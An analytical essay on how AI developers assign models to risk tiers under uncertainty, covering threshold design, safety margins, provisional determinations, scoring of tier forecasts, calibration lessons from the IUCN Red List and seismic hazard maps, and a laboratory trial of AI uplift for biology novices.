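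The argument for releasing a model also changes at a threshold. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that once a model reaches a dangerous capability level, a developer can no longer justify releasing it by arguing that it lacks the ability to do harm, and has to add safeguards. This gives the developer a reason to keep arguing that the model lacks that ability for as long as possible, particularly if the safeguards are expensive. Williams and Freund describe this as a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

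### Thresholds defined by an end result

After Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 in June 2026, one critic argued that such thresholds are biased towards the answer "not crossed". CB-2 refers to an end result, the development and use of a novel weapon from start to finish. Evaluators need evidence about every stage to show that a model has crossed it, but they can deny it by finding one stage at which the model falls short. Nobody can ethically test the whole process, so even evaluators acting in good faith can always call the evidence for danger incomplete.

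The size of the bias depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a weapons project has four stages and an evaluator is 80% confident that the model can replace the specialist at each one. The chance that it can do so at all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, if the stages are independent, but could be as high as 80% if the same underlying skill helps at every stage. At 41%, an evaluator who must pick the likelier answer would choose "not crossed", while a cut-off of 25% would require the higher tier's safeguards. The demanding definition therefore leads to inaction mainly when evaluators also require the crossing to be more likely than not.

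The critic proposed keeping the end result as a red line and adding intermediate warning levels below it. Developers would define each level by a measure of one bottleneck, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often an expert has to correct it. They would commit in advance to the measured result that triggers stronger safeguards. A model that removed one bottleneck would trigger some protection, and the developer would have to justify any decision not to escalate. Anthropic's current policy likewise says that "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" may be sensible for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

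Adding levels creates more boundaries to dispute, but it can also reduce how much depends on each dispute. Suppose evaluators place models on a 100-point scale and disagree about any model within three points of a boundary. With one boundary, they disagree over 6 points of the scale, and with three well-separated boundaries, they disagree over 18. If models are spread evenly, there will be three times as many disputes. But if the three boundaries divide the same set of safeguards equally between them, each dispute is over only a third of the safeguards. Adding levels therefore has no clear advantage unless the new boundaries are easier to judge than the old one.

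Measurable triggers can also be unreliable. Suppose Anthropic had set a warning level at the point where generalists outperform specialists in its crop-disease exercise. Mythos 5 would probably have triggered it in June, but the somewhat more capable Mythos 5.1 might not have in September. Each trial had only five or six teams, so luck could easily explain the change. Developers would need larger trials or several triggers for each level, and a rule that one reassuring result does not immediately lower a model's level.

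Intermediate levels still seem worthwhile for novel weapons, because Anthropic has already used safeguards between CB-1 and CB-2 without a formal level for them. A formal level would let outsiders see what triggered those safeguards and object if the company later removed them.

### Acting while the tier is in doubt

The simplest response to doubt is to **take the higher tier**, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. The main drawback is over-restriction. Suppose a developer assesses 100 models, each with a 30% chance of needing tier 3 safeguards. With a cut-off of 0.25, all 100 get the safeguards and about 70 don't need them. If *C* is the loss from protecting a model unnecessarily, and *L*, the loss from leaving a model without safeguards it needs, is three times as large, the developer can expect to lose 70 × *C*. Leaving all 100 unprotected would lose more, 30 × *L* or 90 × *C*. But the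 loss from unnecessary safeguards may fall on vaccine researchers whose questions a classifier blocks, and some of them will switch to a less careful company's model. Frequent false alarms may also make people take the tier less seriously, although Economou and colleagues cite research suggesting that this need not happen if people understand why the alarms occur.

A developer can instead **add a safety margin** by treating a model as over a threshold when its score is slightly below it. Manufacturers do this with "guard bands" when they approve a production process. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes guard bands as approximations of a cost-based cut-off, which suggests a way to choose the size of the margin. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and test errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5.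 If evaluators have no other evidence, a model that scores 56.6 has a 25% chance of a true score of 60 or above, so a probability cut-off of 0.25 gives a margin of 3.4 points. If missing safeguards were nine times as bad as needless ones, the margin would be 6.4 points.

Margins also cause over-restriction, but mostly near the threshold. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) finds that as the cost of wrongly approving a bad process rises, manufacturers should approve fewer bad processes but will reject more good ones, especially those that barely meet the standard. For AI, the harder problem is knowing how large the error is. Anthropic dropped a sixfold buffer from its policy in October 2024 because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the margin that the EU's Code requires.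 Developers should also avoid counting the same doubt twice. If evaluators' probabilities already allow for test error, adding a margin would make the decision more cautious than intended.

A third option is to **apply the safeguards without declaring the tier**, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. This protects people immediately and weakens the incentive to deny that a model has crossed a threshold, because the developer has already accepted most of the consequences. But the developer has no stated duty to keep the safeguards, so it can weaken them without announcing a change of tier. Other companies also have no tier decision to respond to.

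A **provisional determination with a review date** has firmer consequences. The developer assigns the higher tier now and says when it will reconsider and what evidence would change its mind. It also has to decide what happens if the evidence is still unclear on that date. Anthropic's evidence was still unclear long after its provisional decision on Claude Opus 4. The developer benefits from delay if the determination expires, but a temporary restriction can become permanent if it continues. Requiring the developer to explain each renewal would at least make it look at the question again. Reviews should be able to raise the tier as well as lower it. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to do a follow-up assessment while it upgraded a model's safeguards, to confirm that the model did not need even stronger ones.

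Finally, the developer can **seek more evidence first**. This is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. With a pooled probability of 0.47 and *L* three times *C*, installing the safeguards now has an expected cost of 0.53 × *C*. The 520-prompt test for a 1-in-1,000 harm rate would not change the decision, because even a perfect score would leave the probability at 41%, above the cut-off. Kaur gives an example of a more discriminating test, a campaign that would get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign got no harmful output, the panel's 47% would fall to about 9%, and the developer could leave the safeguards out. Allowing for both possible results, the expected cost would fall from 0.53 × *C* to about 0.19 × *C*, so the campaign would be worth running if it cost less than about a third of *C*.

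That calculation leaves out harm during the wait. If the public is already using the model, or staff are using it widely, the developer should keep the higher tier's safeguards in place until the results arrive. For an unreleased model, waiting may only delay release, but competitors won't necessarily wait too. Laboratory studies can also become outdated before they finish. A developer should therefore set a deadline for the evidence and say in advance which tier will apply if it doesn't arrive.

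### A single label or a distribution?

The case for publishing a single tier is strongest in law, because an inspector can check whether a company has installed the tier 3 safeguards, but not whether it has behaved suitably for a system with a 47% chance of needing them. Customers and the company's own engineers also need to know which rules apply.

If a developer reported a distribution without a label, it could avoid committing to any tier's safeguards. It could tell a regulator that tier 2 was the most likely tier and tell safety researchers that it was taking the 10% chance of tier 4 seriously. A label also makes companies easier to compare, but only if it has similar consequences at each company. Ziosi and colleagues note that some developers use thresholds to decide when to stop a release, while others use them to trigger particular safeguards.

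However, a developer can publish both the distribution and a label derived from it by a rule announced in advance. The Met Office has used such a rule, set out in a draft by Economou and colleagues, to suggest at least an amber warning if the chance of medium or heavier rainfall exceeds 40% or the chance of the heaviest category exceeds 20%, and a red warning if the chance of the heaviest category exceeds 60%. The rule gives tier 3 when applied to the invented panel's pooled distribution. The developer would publish "tier 3" with the pooled probabilities, and its duties would be just as clear as if it had published the label alone.

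Publishing the rule also lets people criticize it. Economou and colleagues object that the Met Office's percentages are not based on any stated losses. Under the simple cost formula, a 60% cut-off makes sense only if issuing a needless red warning is one and a half times as bad as failing to issue a needed one, and readers can question whether anyone holds that view.

A company might still use the published doubts to fight enforcement, arguing that the panel itself gave a 53% chance that the system was below tier 3. The law could prevent this by basing the duty on the panel's probability rather than the system's true tier, which nobody can observe. The company would then have to show that the panel broke its own procedure or reached an unreasonable probability.

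This would increase the pressure on evaluators whose answers are close to the cut-off. If the pooled probability were 0.26, one of the five could bring it below 0.25 by lowering their figure by 0.06. At 0.47, the label would stay the same even if D, the most worried evaluator, changed their figure from 0.80 to zero, because the pooled probability would fall only to 0.31.

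## Can a tier judgement be checked afterwards?

A cut-off works only if the probabilities compared with it are reasonably accurate. Evaluators are *calibrated* if the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time, and the same holds for their other probabilities. Weather forecasters can check their calibration within a few months because they learn each day whether it rained, but AI evaluators rarely find out which tier a system was really in.

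Tier judgements are hard to check afterwards, partly because the worst harms are rare. Suppose evaluators give each of 20 models a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the true chance is 5%. There would still be a 36% chance that none of the models causes one, so the absence of a catastrophe would do little to show that the estimate was five times too low.

Safeguards also make it hard to tell whether a tier judgement was right. If a developer restricts a tier 3 model and nobody misuses it, the safeguards may have worked or the model may never have been dangerous. Tiers based on expected harm have this problem in full, but tiers based on capability partly avoid it, because testers can still examine a version of the model without its safeguards.

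Calibration alone is too easy a standard. If 30% of all models belong in tier 3 or higher, an evaluator who says "30%" about every model is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

### Scoring a tier distribution

The *ranked probability score*, which meteorologists developed for ordered categories, rewards evaluators both for calibration and for telling cases apart. It adds up the squared errors in the cumulative probabilities, so lower is better. With four tiers,

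RPS = (*e*₂ − *o*₂)² + (*e*₃ − *o*₃)² + (*e*₄ − *o*₄)²,

where *e*ₖ is the exceedance probability for tier *k*, and *o*ₖ is 1 if the system turns out to be in tier *k* or higher and 0 if it does not.

The invented panel's averaged forecast has exceedance probabilities of 0.92, 0.47 and 0.10. If the system turns out to be in tier 3, the score is 0.08² + 0.53² + 0.10², or about 0.30. A flat label of tier 2 is equivalent to a forecast of 1, 0 and 0, which scores 1.

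| True tier | Averaged forecast | Label "tier 2" | Evaluator C | Evaluator D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2 | 1.58 | 0.68 |

The tier 2 label scores better than the forecast if tier 2 is correct, but much worse if the system is more dangerous. If the panel's probabilities are accurate, the forecast will average 0.41 and the label 0.65, where lower is better. The penalty is larger for bigger misses, so the label scores 1 if the true tier is 3 and 2 if it is 4. Evaluators get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, so they have no reason to exaggerate.

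One result is weak evidence of who is the better judge. C scores far better than D if the true tier is 2, and far worse if it is 3. The score also gives every boundary equal weight, so mistaking tier 4 for tier 3 counts as much as mistaking tier 2 for tier 1. An organiser who cares more about the top boundary can give errors there more weight, as long as the weights are fixed in advance.

### Do threatened species go extinct?

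Safeguards cause the same problem for Red List assessors. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that listing a species can lead people to protect it, so its survival doesn't prove the listing wrong.

*Rates of movement of threatened bird species between IUCN Red List categories* (Brooke, Butchart and colleagues, 2008) compares the fates of threatened birds with the extinction probabilities in the Red List's criterion E. It covers movements between categories worldwide from 1988 to 2004 and, using historical accounts, in Australia as far back as 1750. Birds moved from Vulnerable to Endangered at about the predicted rate, but extinctions were half as frequent as predicted in Australia and a tenth as frequent worldwide.

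Brooke and colleagues estimated that conservation may have cut the number of global extinctions from 19 to 3. If 3 is a tenfold shortfall, the criteria predicted about 30. Conservation could explain roughly 16 of the 27 extinctions that didn't happen, and the rest may have been predicted because the risk attached to Critically Endangered is too high. The figure of 19 is an estimate of what would have happened without conservation, so nobody can check it directly.

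Researchers can avoid the problem by using species that disappeared before anyone could list them. In *Protocol for listing threatened species can forecast extinction*, Keith, McCarthy and colleagues (2004) studied 18 pairs of bird and mammal species, each with one extinct and one surviving member. Eight assessors applied several risk-ranking systems using data from before the extinctions. Individual assessors' performance varied substantially, but it improved when they included uncertainty in their estimates and combined their judgements. The rankings then matched the outcome in 70–80% of pairs and contradicted it in 10–20%.

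That is better than guessing, but with 18 pairs, each one changes the result by more than five percentage points. The design also tests only whether assessors can tell which of two species is in more danger. They could pass while placing both species a category too low, and the same error would be a serious failure when assigning AI systems to tiers.

Other researchers have assigned Red List categories to simulated animal populations early in a simulation, then let it run to see whether the species dies out. Akçakaya and colleagues report that the criteria classified doomed species as threatened long before they went extinct. This shows that the criteria work if real populations behave like the simulated ones, but the criteria and the simulations rest on similar ecological theory. Nearly all the review's authors also belong to the IUCN commission that developed the criteria. Still, the Red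 List has been tested in several independent ways, and no AI developer can yet claim the same for its tiers.

### Do hazard models match recorded shaking?

Seismologists test predictions of how often the ground shakes by combining many sites, because testing one site would take centuries. If a map shows the shaking expected once in *T* years, the share of sites where shaking exceeds that level within *t* years should be about 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*). Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compared this prediction with historical records from five countries or regions.

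| Place | Years of records | Map | Predicted share of sites | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | Once in 475 years | 29% | 6% |
| Japan | 510 | Once in 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | Once in 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | Once in 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | Once in 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

Any one of these gaps could be due to chance. In *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations*, Vanneste, Stein and colleagues (2018) generated artificial earthquake histories from the same assumptions as a map, and individual histories still differed widely from the map. But if each record were equally likely to fall above or below the prediction, all five would fall below it only about 3% of the time.

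Salditch and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to how the maps were compared with historical records. Hazard models predict ground acceleration, while historical records describe what people felt and what was damaged. The equations that convert one into the other work well for typical shaking but overstate the effects of unusually strong shaking, which matters most for these maps. Correcting the equations in California reduced the gap by 40–70%. Using median hazard instead of the mean reduced it by only about 10%.

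Salditch and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic fault in the hazard models. That seems a little too confident, since the correction leaves 30–60% of the gap in California, and they expect it to work elsewhere but haven't shown that it does. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2020) had earlier suggested, in *California Historical Intensity Mapping Project (CHIMP)*, that the state may also have had an unusually quiet period.

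The 2023 US model did better. Petersen and colleagues compared a near-final version with shaking across most of the lower 48 states from 1906 to 2020 and found good agreement. However, the record of past shaking uses ground-motion models to fill gaps, so the comparison is partly between one model and another.

Instrument records avoid the conversion problem but cover a shorter period. Iervolino, Chioccarelli and Cito (2023), in *Testing three seismic hazard models for Italy via multi-site observations*, used 143 stations that had operated for up to about 50 years. They simulated 500,000 earthquake histories under each of three rival models to find how many times the stations should have recorded shaking above the mapped level.

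Each of the three earthquake hazard models implied at least 75 recordings of the peak acceleration it expected once in 50 years. The stations made only 46 to 55, depending on the model, so all three models failed the test. For acceleration expected once in 2,475 years, the test would have accepted any number of recordings from zero to five or six, and all three models passed, two of them with no recordings at all. The models received the same verdict in nine of 12 comparisons, although their estimates for a city such as L'Aquila can differ by more than 35%.

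The data were therefore most informative about the mildest shaking and almost useless for choosing between the models' estimates of the rarest shaking. AI incident records will probably have the same weakness. Frequent minor incidents could expose bad estimates of minor harm, but a few years without a catastrophe would be consistent with almost any estimate of how likely one is.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

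Controlled trials can test one link in the argument for a tier without waiting for an attack. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 people AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to complete their tasks, which used a harmless virus and resembled the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

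At the start, the AI group could use OpenAI's o4-mini, o3, GPT-4.5 and several GPT-4 models, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial, the latter only four days before it ended. None had safety classifiers switched on. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

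| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The last row shows the main result. Four people succeeded with AI and five without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through most of the steps.

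Computer-based tests had suggested a larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much less AI helps in the laboratory, but it does support Ho and Berg's doubts about inferring practical help from benchmark scores. Participants in both halves of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

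### Was the precaution of 2025 a mistake?

The trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 with stricter safeguards as a precaution. The results make it less likely that such models gave the average novice a lot of help. They can't show the effect of Opus 4 alone, because participants could switch freely between models.

The results also provide little evidence about unusual people. If AI would greatly help only the most capable 1% of novices, a group of 77 would have a 46% chance of including none of them. Anthropic's threshold covered people with basic technical backgrounds, who might get more out of a model than most of these participants did. Hong and colleagues gave participants only four hours of training in using AI, and they warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker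 would have to obtain.

Even a clear finding that Opus 4 was harmless wouldn't show that Anthropic had decided badly, because a cautious cut-off will often lead to needless safeguards. A long run of needless safeguards would be stronger evidence. If evaluators gave each of ten models a 30% chance of needing the safeguards, and those estimates were accurate, the chance that none of the models would need them is under 3%, assuming the cases were independent.

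The trial was also a rare test of experts' predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest to the actual results, predicting 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were furthest away, predicting 30% and 40%.

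This is a reason not to give specialists more weight simply because they know the subject, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists mainly erred by overestimating novices in general. Their median forecasts implied that AI would multiply success by only about 1.3, compared with about 2 for the superforecasters.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the trial results, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may just have followed the group. The trial could show who had misjudged novices in a laboratory, but not whose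 outbreak estimate was right.

### Other ways to check an AI tier

Developers can retest the same model when better tools and tests become available. If a stronger test shows that the model could do something its evaluators thought it couldn't, the original tier was too low. If the model fails the stronger test too, that is weaker evidence that the tier was right, because the new test may also not have brought out the model's best performance. Developers would need to keep the old model, including versions without safeguards, and judge it against the original threshold. Anthropic made this harder for Claude Opus 4.6 when it removed the research threshold that had caused the most doubt.

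Incident records can reveal dangers that testers missed. To estimate how often misuse succeeds, though, researchers also need to know how many people tried. Developers could record the attempts their safeguards blocked and give a sample to testers, who would check whether the model would have provided useful help without those safeguards. This would help distinguish models that are safe in themselves from those that are safe only because their safeguards work, but it would miss attackers nobody noticed.

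A blind re-assessment is a quicker check. A second team would receive the same evidence, but not the first team's conclusion, and give its own probabilities. If the two teams' probabilities differed widely, at least one team would have to be wrong, though both could still be wrong if they agreed.

Researchers could combine this with the design Keith and colleagues used for extinct species. They could pair an older model that later proved to have a dangerous ability with one that did not, give evaluators only the evidence available before each release, and score their probabilities against the later results. This would require evaluators who don't recognise the models, and they may be hard to find because the models are so well known.
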